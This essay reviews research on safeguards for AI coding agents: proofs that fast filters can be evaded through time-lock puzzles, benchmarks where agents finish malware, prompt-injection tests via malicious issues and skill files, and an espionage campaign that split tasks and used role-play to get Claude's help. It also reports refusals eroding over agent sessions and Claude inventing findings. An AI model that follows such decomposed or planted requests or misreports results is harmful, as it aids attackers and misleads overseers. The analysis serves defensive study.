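Rice's theorem holds however long the checker runs. Real misuse classifiers have limited time, because a company has to run them on a great many requests. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, asked what follows when a filter is weaker than the model it guards.

Ball and colleagues consider a company that does not trust its model and places a filter in front of it. The company can train the filter by trying prompts on the model, but the filter has no access to the model's internal workings and runs significantly faster than the model. It also has to let through nearly all innocent prompts, and there are many different ones. They prove that for some models no such filter can work, because any such filter will fail to distinguish some harmful prompts from innocent ones.

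The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. A time-lock puzzle is quick to make but slow to solve, and using more processors does not speed up the solution. Rivest and colleagues proposed one in 1996. Multiply two large primes, p and q, to get n, choose a number r, and ask for the remainder when r, raised to the power 2^t, is divided by n:

r^(2^t) mod n

Without the primes p and q, the only known way to find it is to square r, take the remainder, and repeat this t times. Someone who knows the primes can first replace the exponent 2^t with its remainder on division by (p − 1)(q − 1), which removes nearly all the work.

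For example, if p = 3, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 5, then n = 33. Squaring r five times, taking the remainder on division by 33 each time, gives 4, 16, 25, 31 and 4. The shortcut first computes (p − 1)(q − 1) = 20 and divides 2^5 = 32 by it, which leaves 12. Then 2^12 = 4,096, which also leaves 4 on division by 33. If t were in the billions, the repeated squaring would take a long time, but the shortcut would still be quick.

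In the proof, an attacker makes such a puzzle and encrypts a harmful request using the solution as the key. The result looks like random digits to anyone who has not solved the puzzle. Language models use random numbers to choose their words, so the attacker generates an innocent prompt with these digits in place of the random numbers, and it reads like any other prompt. The model that receives it recovers the digits from the words, solves the puzzle and carries out the hidden request. The filter does not have enough time to solve the puzzle, so it cannot read the request.

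Ball and colleagues prove a stronger result for models that cooperate with the attacker. If the model and the attacker share a secret, even a filter more powerful than the model fails, as long as the filter stays within the computing limits that theorists usually regard as feasible. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. If the model instead has a public key that anyone may use, the filter fails as long as secure public-key encryption exists.

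Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for filters on replies, again assuming time-lock puzzles. For any model, there is another that gives harmful replies, and no efficient filter can distinguish these from the original model's replies, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. The proof defines harm in a special way, making it depend on the solution to a puzzle hidden in the reply. They justify this definition on the grounds that filtering replies is trivial when harm is easy to recognise. As a harder case, they imagine a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients.

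Unlike a puzzle, which enough computing would solve, the folder routine does not contain the name of the person who will hold the key, so no amount of computing could extract it.

These are all existence results, and Ball and colleagues admit that the model they construct may be contrived. It searches its prompts for puzzles because they designed it to, and ordinary training would not make a coding model do this. They argue that weaknesses cryptographers once thought artificial have led to real attacks, such as the theft of more than $60 million from programs on the Ethereum blockchain in 2016. That is a good reason not to promise that a filter is secure, but it does not make this particular attack likely.

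A company could also avoid the result about weaker filters by using a filter as powerful as the model. Ball and colleagues ask why it would then need the untrusted model at all. It might need both because a model trained to judge requests may be poor at writing software, though running both would be expensive. Ball and colleagues' theorems also don't rule out a filter that reads the model's internal activity. Glukhov and colleagues don't rule it out either, but they doubt that anyone could easily guarantee its reliability.

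These theorems rule out certain guarantees, but they do not imply any particular failure rate. A filter could miss half of all harmful requests, or one in a million, and still be consistent with them. The lack of a guarantee matters most when an attacker has the skill and patience to look for the requests a filter misses.

### Evidence from outside the text

Glukhov and colleagues conclude that companies should treat the problem as one of computer security, a field that has long had to manage problems it cannot fully solve. They recommend measures such as access controls and user monitoring, which use information that is not in a program's text.

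Bayes' rule shows how much such information can add. For a request that came from either an extortionist or an honest user,

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence, if an extortionist) / P(evidence, if an honest user)

Suppose, using invented figures, that one in 10,000 requests for the folder routine comes from an extortionist. If extortionists and honest users word the request in the same way, the text doesn't change that probability. Now suppose the same account had earlier asked for a letter demanding payment for the return of files, and that extortionists are 1,000 times more likely than honest users to do that. The probability that the user is an extortionist rises from 0.01% to about 9%. That would justify a closer look at the account, though the user is still probably honest.

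A coding agent often has more context than a chatbot. The project may include a function for restoring files, documentation for customers, and settings that show where the key goes. But an attacker who expects these to be checked can write them too. A verified employer or a long record of ordinary work is harder to fake, which is the reasoning behind vetted access. Irregular's scheme does not use this history and rates each prompt in isolation. Irregular acknowledges that it may therefore miss an attacker who splits a request across several prompts.

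Another approach is to make the agent supply some of the missing information. *EPISTEME* (Bobadilla, Cesarano and colleagues, 2026) does this because a tool call does not show why the agent made it. The harness runs a command only after the model declares what kind of action it is, then compares the declaration with what the command did. In tests on ImpossibleBench, a set of tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating, the declarations exposed cheating.

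This is useful against an agent that does something other than what it declares. It would not distinguish between the two users of the folder routine, because in both cases the agent would declare that it was encrypting files and then encrypt them. The declaration covers the agent's reason for the command, but the agent may have no information about the user's reason beyond the request.

### Requests with the intent removed

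Xu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Harmful Intent Dissolves into Technical Detail*, built a test of how often agents miss harm when a request describes a series of legitimate operations but not what they accomplish together. They divided cybersecurity into areas and subareas, then generated requests across all of them with any explicit statement of intent removed. A panel of language models checked that each request still involved a harmful capability. The resulting requests, about 2,200 in total, cover more of the field than earlier collections, and the intent behind them is less explicit.

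Xu and colleagues ran nine agents on these requests in OpenHands, an open-source harness, and presented the work at a conference on agentic systems in San Jose in May 2026. Safety varied widely between areas of cybersecurity, so an agent that does well on a test confined to a few areas may do badly in others.

They also compared detecting harm at the initial prompt, which the agent could refuse, with detecting it at each step of the work, where a guardrail checked the agent's next action. Checking every step detected significantly more harmful cases, though it still missed a non-trivial fraction. The improvement makes sense if later steps contain evidence that the request lacked. In the folder example, the request might not mention who will hold the key, but a later command that sends the only copy to an outside address would be a strong clue.

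"Harmful" here describes what the requested operations could do, which the judges confirmed, rather than what a particular user wants them for. Some of the 2,200 requests could presumably come from a security team testing its own systems. A high detection rate would show that an agent recognises dangerous capabilities, but we would also need its false alarm rate on honest requests for the same operations to show that it can tell attackers from defenders.

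Ba and colleagues found a comparable pattern in CIBER. Agents defended well against explicit threats, scoring above zero on the test's security scale, but scored below −20 on hazards that take reasoning or technical knowledge to recognise. Many of the RedCode scenarios behind the test are merely faulty programs, so part of that gap may reflect agents' failure to notice bugs more than a failure to notice malicious intent.

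Checking every step of a long task requires running a guardrail many times, so Xu and colleagues tried a "dry-run simulation", in which the agent's own model works through the likely actions and their consequences before anything runs. This recovered a meaningful part of the improvement from step-by-step checking. Rice's theorem allows this kind of analysis since it is approximate. The model predicts what will probably happen and can be wrong.

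An agent may also fail to use predictions. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) distinguishes between a prediction tool, which the agent can choose not to call and whose warnings it can ignore, and a guard, which intercepts proposed actions and can block them. A dry run inside the agent's own model is closer to the tool, because the same model that missed the harm in the request has to predict the consequences and decide whether to stop.

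## What happens to refusals inside a code project

A coding agent calls the model many times in one session, often in a folder that already contains part of a program. The model can refuse a task on one call and take it up on a later one. It may also accept a request that looks ordinary and find the harmful part only when it reads the files.

*Breaking the Code* (Saha, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced JAWS-Bench, a test that gives agents malicious programming tasks in folders containing progressively more code. It checks both whether the agent refused and whether the resulting program works.

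### From an empty folder to a half-written project

The folder in which an agent reads, edits and runs files is its workspace. JAWS-Bench has three kinds:

- **Empty.** The agent receives one of 182 written requests for a malicious program and has to write it from scratch. The requests come from RMCBench.
- **One incomplete file.** In 100 cases, also from RMCBench, the workspace holds a malicious program with a gap in it, which the agent has to fill.
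- **Several files.** In 180 cases, the workspace holds a whole malicious project in which one function has no body.

Saha and colleagues created the multi-file projects by having a model without the usual refusals write 182 of them, based on the requests from the empty workspace. They checked each project with a code analyser and a malware-scanning service, read it themselves, and dropped two.

They judged each result by four successive questions. Did the agent comply? Is the result harmful? Does the code parse, meaning that it has no syntax errors? Does it run to the end without failing? A case has to pass each question to count towards the next, and every percentage is a share of all the cases in that workspace. These are the averages across models:

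| Workspace | Agent complied | Result harmful | Harmful code parses | Harmful code runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 60.5% | 57.8% | 52.3% | 27.2% |
| One incomplete file | 77.7% | 71.2% | 26.0% | 4.3% |
| Several files | 84.0% | 74.1% | 59.9% | 31.3% |

In their abstract, Saha and colleagues report an attack success rate of about 75% with several files and a runnable code share of 32%, both slightly above these averages. Only the empty-workspace row includes a seventh model, Llama 3 8B, which complied more than any other. Without it, attack success in the empty workspace is 54.3%, so the rise is steeper than the table shows.

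The rise in compliance comes mainly from the models that complied least in the empty workspace. GPT-4.1 complied with 33% of requests there, but with 98% when the workspace held one file and 97% when it held several. OpenAI's o1 went from 24% to 60% with one file and 65% with several. But compliance fell with one file for Mistral Large, from 77% to 57%, and for Llama 3.1 70B, from 74% to 56%.

Saha and colleagues attribute those falls to editing errors rather than caution. In roughly half of the one-file runs, the agent failed at least one edit because it could not find the text to replace. In about 11%, the problem lasted until the end of the run. They instruct their judge to treat an unfilled gap as a refusal, so an agent that tried and failed to complete the malware could count as having refused. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, a 2026 paper, avoids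 this by counting a refusal only when the model declines because the action is harmful or forbidden.

The rule for harm has the opposite effect. In the empty workspace, a response counts as harmful only if the agent produces something harmful or a guide to writing it. In the other two, the judge counts any code that fills the gap as harmful because it completes a malicious program, even if that code would be harmless by itself. Saha and colleagues removed a function from whichever file had the most functions and did not pick it for being dangerous, so the missing part could be as ordinary as a routine that reads a settings file. Some of the increase in attack success may therefore come from the change in scoring.

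Someone who can supply a malicious project with only one function missing also has less to gain from the agent than someone starting with nothing. Saha and colleagues call the people in the three settings naive, capable and expert attackers. The high rates with several files mean that agents seldom refuse to finish an expert's malware, but the expert already had most of it.

The last column needs similar care, because a program can finish without an error and still fail to do the intended damage. With one file, most harmful results did not run because components were missing, edits were botched or the program had no entry point. With several files, much of the supporting code was already in place, and about 42% of the harmful results ran, close to the 47% in the empty workspace and far above the 6% with one file.

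### Wording, files and the limits of the test

Some of the requests in the empty workspace name the attack, while others describe the same program without openly malicious terms. Attack success averaged 44.8% for the explicit requests and 70.7% for the others. For GPT-4.1, the rates were 15% and 49%. Saha and colleagues give two conflicting figures for o1 on the requests without malicious terms, 26.5% and 64.7%. Only the lower figure fits o1's overall rate.

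This difference in wording may partly explain the effect of the files. When the malicious purpose is spread across a project, the user's request no longer has to name it, so a model that reacts mainly to alarming words has less to react to. Saha and colleagues also think the files make the task look like routine code completion, an idea that *Refused in Chat, Written in Code* (2026) develops further with GitHub Copilot. The results from Saha and colleagues fit both explanations. A test to separate them would have to change only the files, keeping the wording of the request and the scoring the same.

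The agents ran in OpenHands and could create, change, delete and run any file in the workspace without approval, though Saha and colleagues restricted their network access. These permissions suit a test of misuse, because a user who wants malware would approve the agent's actions anyway. They would be generous for a test of accidental damage.

Saha and colleagues used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to judge compliance and harm, and compared its verdicts with their own on 100 samples. They found three disagreements, all in the empty workspace and all involving a verdict of "unclear". This is good evidence that the judge applied the rules as intended, but it does not settle whether a harmless function in a malicious project should count as a harmful result. A separate agent judged whether programs ran, and it was right in all 50 cases they checked, though with a sample that small, an error rate of up to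 about 6% is still plausible.

A larger limitation is that all seven models date from 2025 or earlier, and none is a Claude or Gemini model. The empty-workspace test was repeated in two other harnesses, with attack success rates of 31% in SWE-Agent and 28% in OpenAI's Codex, compared with 32% for GPT-4.1 in OpenHands. This suggests that OpenHands was not unusually permissive. But the Codex run used GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini because GPT-4.1 was unavailable, so both the model and the harness differed in that comparison.

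### The same models without an agent

Saha and colleagues sent the explicit requests to the same seven models without OpenHands or its tools, to find out how much the agent itself contributed.

| Model | Attack success without an agent | Attack success with an agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% | 15.0% |
| o1 | 10.0% | 18.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43.4% | 63.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.3% | 26.3% |
| Mistral Large | 32.4% | 57.5% |
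| Llama 3.1 70B | 53.8% | 60.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35.0% | 72.5% |

The reported attack success rate was 1.6 times higher on average with an agent than without one. That figure is the mean of seven ratios, which gives a lot of weight to models with a low attack success rate without an agent, such as Qwen3-235B. The average rate rose from 31.4% to 44.8%, or 1.4 times. The comparison covers only explicit requests in an empty workspace, so it does not measure what an agent adds when the folder already contains files.

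GPT-4.1 showed the opposite pattern. Saha and colleagues report that it still agreed to help in about 35% of the agent runs, but often wrote no files because it asked a clarifying question that nobody was there to answer. Running it as an agent seems to have made little difference to its willingness to help.

In the logs, Saha and colleagues found sessions in which the model first refused and later wrote the program. In their published example, GPT-4.1 declines, and OpenHands automatically sends a standard message to continue. The model then makes a new plan, recasts the request as an educational exercise and starts creating a file. They say later tool calls in such sessions expand fragments into full programs, and conclude that planning, tool use and self-correction gradually erode the original refusal.

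The automatic message makes that conclusion less certain. Normally a refusal ends the agent's loop, as any reply without a tool call does, and stands until the user writes again. But OpenHands was running unattended, so the harness sent the automatic message, which in effect repeated the request. A model without tools might also have given in to a second request. The weakness still matters in practice, because a real user can be just as persistent, but it may come from repetition more than from tools.

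The logs show that an agent can reverse a refusal within a session. Saha and colleagues do not count how often this happened, and the logs do not show how much of the increase it explains. The paper also reports no run without the automatic message. The agent had up to 100 rounds to produce something harmful, which could raise attack success even if a lapse was unlikely in any one round.

*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviews 274 papers and concludes that a model's safety training does not fully carry over to agents. It cites JAWS-Bench and two other studies as evidence that putting a model inside an agent makes it more vulnerable. This describes the pattern fairly but does not establish its cause.

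### Possible reasons for the lost refusals

A model may refuse in words more readily than it withholds an action. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) tested five models on 384 sets of matched harmful requests, with and without tools. In chat, the models refused 44% to 76% of the requests. With tools, each model made unsafe tool calls on some of the requests it had refused in chat, from 11% to 54% of them depending on the model.

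These percentages include only requests that the model had already refused, so they do not simply reflect a general reluctance to refuse. Some reversals might have occurred even if the same request had been repeated in chat, since a model's replies vary. The models named in the results are openly released, including Mistral-7B and Qwen3-14B, which are much smaller than the models in commercial coding agents.

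Another possibility is that the usual agent format gives a model no obvious way to decline. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) found that GPT-4o and GPT-5 never refused the harmful tasks in AgentHarm, a general test of agent misuse, when they ran as plain tool-calling agents. After the researchers added a safety-reasoning step and a tool for refusing, with no further training, the models went ahead without refusing on fewer than 10% of the tasks.

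The size of that change suggests that the ability to recognise these tasks as harmful was already there. The researchers added the reasoning step and the refusal tool together, so we can't tell which mattered more. Not every task succeeded even when there were no refusals, since GPT-4o's harm score as a plain agent was only 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Saha and colleagues tried a simpler approach on their multi-file projects, adding a system prompt instruction that told the agent to check the request and the workspace for possible harm before starting, and to refuse if it found any. They tested one model from each of the five families. Compliance fell by 19 to 43 percentage points for four of the models and hardly changed for the fifth, Qwen3-235B.

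So at least some models can recognise malware in a project when prompted to look for it, which suggests that they fail partly because they don't check. The instruction is still a weak guardrail. GPT-4.1 had complied in 97% of these cases, and even the largest reduction Saha and colleagues observed would leave it complying in more than half. They report no equivalent test on legitimate projects, so we don't know how many false alarms the instruction would cause.

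### Harmful instructions from outsiders

Two tests from the summer of 2026 examine newer commercial agents, but they test prompt injection, where the user's own request is harmless. They measure whether an agent notices and rejects a planted instruction, while JAWS-Bench measures what an agent does for a user who wants malware. As with the refusal tests compared earlier, a higher or lower rate than in JAWS-Bench is not evidence that agents have improved or worsened.

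*IssueTrojanBench* (Singh, Yang and Chen, 2026) tested Cursor, Claude Code and Codex Desktop on malicious issues. Issues are bug reports or requests posted on a software project's page, and developers increasingly ask agents to resolve them. Singh and colleagues turned six genuine issues from two Python projects into 696 malicious variants and ran each one in six combinations of agent and model (set-up summarised in Promptfoo's *Malicious GitHub Issue Injection Against Coding Agents*). The agent carried out the unsafe action in 2,776 of 4,176 runs, or 66.5%.

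Singh and colleagues found that nearly all the rejections came from the models and very few from the harnesses around them. According to a blog post about the paper, also called *IssueTrojanBench* (2026), 82.9% of the 1,400 rejected runs ended in an explicit refusal by the model. In the other 17.1%, the agent distrusted the source of the instruction. The harnesses' own enforcement stopped none of the runs. Explicit refusals thus occurred in about 28% of all runs.

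GPT-5.3 Codex carried out the unsafe action in 84.8% of runs in both Codex Desktop and Cursor, and Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 did so in 41.1% of runs in both Cursor and Claude Code, so changing the harness made no difference to either model's rate. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, helps explain why. None of the agents' harness prompts included instructions on which requests to refuse on policy grounds, so protection against misuse depended on the model and any checks by its provider.

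Sonnet 4.6 rejected every attempt to make it leave a hidden script behind or overload the computer, but it accepted 83.3% of the instructions to install a fake software package and 69.4% of those to weaken the agent's own settings. Programmers routinely install packages and edit settings, and the harm depends on what the package contains or why someone wants the setting changed. A model that judges the action by its appearance will tend to accept such requests.

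Promptfoo cautions that six original issues from two projects are not a representative sample of what agents encounter. All the variants were derived from those six, and every run used the same task prompt from the developer. The 4,176 runs therefore provide much less evidence than 4,176 independent runs would, and 66.5% is not an estimate of how often attacks succeed in practice.

*Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, August 2026) found even fewer refusals. A skill file contains instructions, sometimes accompanied by scripts, that an agent loads to learn how to do a particular job. Developers often copy these files from public collections. Yang and colleagues took 471 commands from a public library of simulated attacks and had six language models write innocent-sounding descriptions of them, producing 2,826 malicious skill files.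 They then asked Gemini CLI and Qwen Code to build a simple web application in folders containing these files.

Across 5,629 completed runs, the agents explicitly refused the planted command on safety grounds in 112, or 1.99%. Yang and colleagues classified 96.1% of Gemini CLI's runs and 74.0% of Qwen Code's as exploited. These figures mostly count runs in which the agent said it would execute the command. They confirmed in only one case that the command had run. They attribute this to the restricted test environment and a limit of 120 seconds per run, and treat the stated intention as the security failure. The agents had automatic approval for every action, so no person could intervene after an agent stated that intention.

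Even the stated intention was sometimes hard to judge. Yang and colleagues used three small language models as judges and took the majority verdict, then corrected it where the majority had missed a clear statement. For Qwen Code, the judges agreed no more often than expected by chance. One judge alone would have put the exploitation rate at 22.4%, and another at 94.8%. A human check that concentrated on the disputed runs gave an estimate of 70.9%, close to the uncorrected majority figure of 71.6%. The broad result for Qwen Code is therefore credible, but relying on a single judge could have given a very different result.

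Only 13% of the 843 runs in which the attack failed contained an explicit refusal. In about half, the agent never mentioned the planted step, and in many others it mentioned the step but moved on without committing to it. Qwen Code skipped the step 74 times because it seemed irrelevant to building a web application. A test that recorded only attack success would count all of these runs as successful defences, although in most of them the agent did not recognise any danger. An agent that overlooks an instruction in one project could easily follow it in another.

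## Harmful goals spread over ordinary development steps

In JAWS-Bench, the harmful purpose was present from the start, in the user's request or in the project files. A user can also spread it over a session in messages that each look like ordinary programming work. A guardrail that checks one message at a time may let them all through, even though it would have blocked the same task as a single request.

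One reason is that weak evidence accumulates. Suppose, with invented figures, that one session in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, and that a session contains six requests, each five times as likely to come from an attacker as from an honest programmer. Judged alone, any one of them raises the probability of an attack from 0.01% to about 0.05%, far too little to justify a block. If the six were independent pieces of evidence, their ratios would multiply:

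5⁶ = 15,625

The probability of an attack would then be about 61%. Real requests are not independent, because an honest programmer who needs one part of a backup tool will probably need the others too, so the true probability for a session would usually be lower. But a guardrail that checks each message separately would never estimate it at more than 0.05%.

The meaning of a message can also depend on earlier messages. For example, whether "Do the same for the remaining files" is harmful depends on what the agent did to the first file. Even when every message is clear, permitted parts can combine into a forbidden program, as Glukhov and colleagues argued.

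Unlike a classifier that reads single messages, the model also receives the earlier conversation, so it usually has the information it needs to recognise a harmful task and refuse it, but a 2026 test of GitHub Copilot suggests that having this information is not enough.

### The same requests in chat and over a session

Abhishek Kumar and Carsten Maple of the Alan Turing Institute published that test in July 2026 as *Refused in Chat, Written in Code*. They ran Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant, inside Microsoft's editor Visual Studio Code with four models, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash. Their 204 harmful prompts came from Hammurabi's Code and two public collections not specific to software, AdvBench and HarmBench.

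Kumar and Maple gave each model every prompt in four ways. Three were baselines: a direct question in chat, a prompt in a data file that the model had to read and answer, and a single request to edit code. In the fourth, they followed a fixed script that spread the request over routine development work. They supplied the harmful questions but none of the answers.

| Collection | Prompts | Harmful responses in each baseline | Harmful responses in the workflow |
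|---|---|---|---|
| Hammurabi's Code | 78 | 8 of 312 | 312 of 312 |
| HarmBench | 75 | 0 of 300 | 300 of 300 |
| AdvBench | 51 | 0 of 204 | 204 of 204 |
| All | 204 | 8 of 816 | 816 of 816 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro gave four of the eight baseline responses. Each model's count was the same in all three baselines, so moving a request into a file or a single code edit made no measurable difference. In the workflow, the first harmful responses appeared after about six exchanges, and Kumar and Maple did not look for a shorter sequence.

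A response counted as harmful only if it was specific, could be acted on and did what the prompt asked, so warnings, partial answers and general discussion did not count. Two expert evaluators, who did not know which model wrote each response, independently marked all 816 workflow responses as harmful.

Kumar and Maple had already checked the 816 responses themselves and found every one harmful. They don't describe mixing in any decoys, such as refusals or vague answers, so the perfect agreement shows little about how readily the evaluators would have rejected a response that wasn't harmful.

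The 816 results are also not separate trials. Kumar and Maple started a new session for each combination of model and condition, and in the workflow they usually added prompts in small batches, so a model would have had its earlier answers in the conversation when the next batch arrived. The results may be closer to a few long sessions that all went wrong than to 816 independent lapses.

Kumar and Maple conclude that the multi-turn workflow caused the failure, but their test cannot separate the effect of programming from the effect of gradual persuasion. Their baselines rule out simpler explanations based on files or code alone. However, all three are single requests, whereas the workflow is a long exchange. Crescendo, an earlier attack that they cite, had already steered models towards harmful answers over several turns of conversation. A long chat with no development work would have been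 a useful fourth baseline.

The study also covers only one product, one scripted procedure and models from two companies, tested between April and June 2026. Copilot is a hosted service, so its filters and hidden instructions can change without notice. Kumar and Maple say the results may not carry over to other coding agents, open models or later versions of the same systems.

Of the 204 prompts, 126 came from the two general collections. The Next Web's *Researchers broke GitHub Copilot's safety by hiding harm in a workflow* mentions two redacted examples, about fooling a breathalyser and smuggling cash out of the United States. Both call for information rather than a program. Much of the result is therefore about using a coding agent to get round a chatbot's refusals. Only the 312 responses to Hammurabi's Code bear directly on harmful software.

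Kumar and Maple did not measure what an attacker would gain. The evaluators read the answers to judge whether someone could act on them, whereas JAWS-Bench at least checked whether the programs ran. Kumar and Maple also did not compare the answers with what the same person could have found through a search engine or an openly released model with its refusals removed.

Still, the test makes chat refusals much weaker evidence of safety. In chat, the four models refused or gave harmless replies to about 99% of these prompts, but they answered all of them under one procedure, and an attacker needs only one that works.

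### Proposed defences and the companies' response

Each of the user's messages looks harmless on its own, and the danger appears only when they are combined. The Next Web describes each step of the failure this way, but the evaluators judged each of the 816 responses harmful by itself. The harmful material appeared complete, as code or data in files that the agent wrote.

Kumar and Maple propose three defences. The first is to inspect those files, which might therefore work without analysing the session. A classifier that would block an answer in chat could be run on the same answer in a file. The second is to monitor the whole session, since no single message contains the full objective. The third is to treat certain recurring justifications for producing sensitive material as warning signs. Kumar and Maple tested none of these defences, and they say that catching this pattern without obstructing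 legitimate security research is an open problem.

Copilot already has a content filter, which GitHub defines as a system that scans prompts and responses for harmful content before the user sees it. Kumar and Maple left the safety filters at their default settings, and no workflow run ended in a refusal or a safe alternative. Either the filter did not scan what the agent wrote into files, or it did and missed the harm.

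Kumar and Maple say they disclosed their findings to the affected companies. The Next Web reported that the two had contacted Anthropic, Google and GitHub for comment, but published no replies. GitHub has a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting security flaws. Its general rules, which are not a response to the paper, refer vulnerabilities in this version of Copilot Chat to Microsoft and exclude conversations that are not about programming.

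### Training on whole conversations

If a model has the whole conversation and still complies, the cause may be safety training that consists mainly of single harmful requests, which gives the model little practice at noticing harm that develops over several. MOCHA, the collection of malicious coding requests mentioned earlier, allows a partial test of this explanation.

*MoCHA* (Zhou, Wahed and colleagues, 2025) collects more than 10,000 prompts across 13 categories of malicious software. For 3,601 of them, a language model split a harmful program into a conversation of at most five requests. The models were tested as chatbots without tools.

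Most models refused far less often when the request was split into parts. The refusal rate fell by 54.1 percentage points for Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, an open model specialised for code, and by 45.0 points for GPT-4o. However, half of the conversations also used known jailbreak techniques, so the drop combines the effect of splitting a task with that of disguising it. Zhou and colleagues also wrote the conversations in advance, whereas a real attacker could adapt each message to the model's last reply.

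Zhou and colleagues then trained nine open models further on MOCHA's training examples, mixed with 10,000 ordinary coding tasks to preserve the models' programming skill. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B's average refusal rate on the two test sets rose from 49.0% to 79.8%, while its average score on ordinary coding problems fell from 80.1 to 79.3. The training also carried over to a category it had not covered. One of the test sets consisted entirely of logic bombs, programs that do their damage when some condition is met, and the same model's refusal rate on that set rose from 38.0% to 71.0% even though the training examples included no logic bombs.

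By comparison, a system prompt telling the models to reject malicious requests helped only modestly. The largest gain was 14.2 points, and one of the Llama models refused less often with the instruction than without it.

Zhou and colleagues report a gain of "up to 32.4%" on outside tests. This is their figure for the average improvement on MaliciousGPT, one of four outside collections, but the nine models' individual gains on that collection average about 25 points and range from zero to 62.2. More importantly for split requests, all four collections contain only single messages, so the figure shows that training on MOCHA carries over to other people's plain requests, but not that a trained model would recognise a new kind of divided task.

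MOCHA's own test sets mix single messages with conversations, and Zhou and colleagues do not report the improvement on conversations separately. They do publish examples in which a trained model helps with the harmless early requests and refuses once the conversation becomes explicitly malicious. This behaviour is sensible, but it depends on the conversation becoming explicit, and by then the user may already have most of the code.

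Further training can therefore restore some of the missing refusals, but we don't know how many honest programmers the trained models would refuse to help. Zhou and colleagues checked whether training made the models less useful by testing them on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of small programming exercises that give a model little reason to suspect harmful intent. A security tester's ordinary questions would be a harder test. The commercial models in the study date from 2024, so the original gap in refusals may have changed since then.

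### Espionage with Claude Code

Training cannot help a model recognise a plan it has not seen. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how attackers exploited this in a real operation, which the company detected in mid-September 2025. The attackers targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic attributed the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group and confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

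The attackers built software that divided the work into small technical tasks and passed them to separate instances of Claude. In Anthropic's words, each task "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation", and the instances lacked the wider context. The attackers also posed as employees of legitimate cybersecurity firms running defensive tests.

The false identity may have mattered as much as dividing the task. Anthropic calls role-play the key to getting Claude to take part, and a firm testing a client's network would make many of the same requests. Anthropic's account does not separate the effects of the two methods, so the case is not a test of dividing tasks alone.

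Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main decisions, such as whether to use stolen passwords. The attackers had to check Claude's results because it frequently overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting login details that did not work.

Anthropic says the "sustained nature of the attack" eventually triggered detection, but gives few other details. At its peak, the attack made thousands of requests, at several operations per second. Over the ten days after detection, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It also improved its classifiers for hacking and began developing systems to detect autonomous attacks early. If this account is right, checks on individual tasks failed, and the pattern of activity over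 time revealed the attack only after it had begun.

Outside researchers doubted several parts of Anthropic's account. In CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, the British security researcher Kevin Beaumont objected that the report contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that defenders can search for on their own systems. He added that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and detectable with existing tools. Jacob Klein, head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, replied that the company shares these indicators privately with partners. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* pointed out that the report named none of the open-source hacking tools involved.

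Some people also doubted how autonomous the operation was. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, wrote that outsiders still did not know which tasks AI had accelerated or how often people had to step in. Klein told CyberScoop that people built the attackers' software and that this was the hardest part. The 80 to 90% refers to work during the attacks, so it presumably leaves out that preparation. Klein estimated that without AI the operation would have taken a team of about ten.

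Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people with dubious studies so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, wondered why Chinese state hackers would choose an American model whose owner was likely to notice them, and suggested that they wanted the attention. Neither point does much to show whether splitting up the tasks worked.

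Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, raised a more relevant doubt. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* quotes him as refusing to believe that attackers could get compliance from these models that nobody else could. Kumar and Maple's results, published eight months later, make the attackers' success easier to believe. They had no privileged access to the models or to Copilot, and their script worked every time. But they asked for harmful text and code and did not direct attacks on live networks.

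Anthropic published none of the attackers' prompts, which Easterly listed among the details defenders would need. Without them, nobody outside the company can judge how innocent each task looked on its own. Some may have been requests that a stricter guardrail should have blocked individually.

### Judging a session instead of a message

Later figures from Anthropic suggest that the espionage group would have been hard to detect from a list of its requests. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. It classified each account's activity using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques, and scored the account's risk from 0 to 100.

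The espionage group received the maximum risk score of 100 but used only 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts and fewer than several low-risk ones. Across all 832 accounts, the number of techniques had a correlation of 0.27 with the risk score and accounted for about 7% of its variation. The group stood out because its software chained the techniques into a continuous operation with little human direction.

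Anthropic devised the score, and the sample contains only accounts that it caught and had enough information to classify. The sample would not include an attacker whose activity looked ordinary at every level. Even so, the figures are a reason to examine how requests fit together as well as the content of each one. Guru and colleagues say that Anthropic is developing signals for long chains of autonomous action, to use alongside the automatic blocking of individual requests.

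The need for such signals has probably grown. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports that the espionage group's way of working has since spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to lone individuals. Publicly available software now reproduces much of what the group had to build. Anthropic selected these cases as notable, so they show who can work this way but not how common it is.

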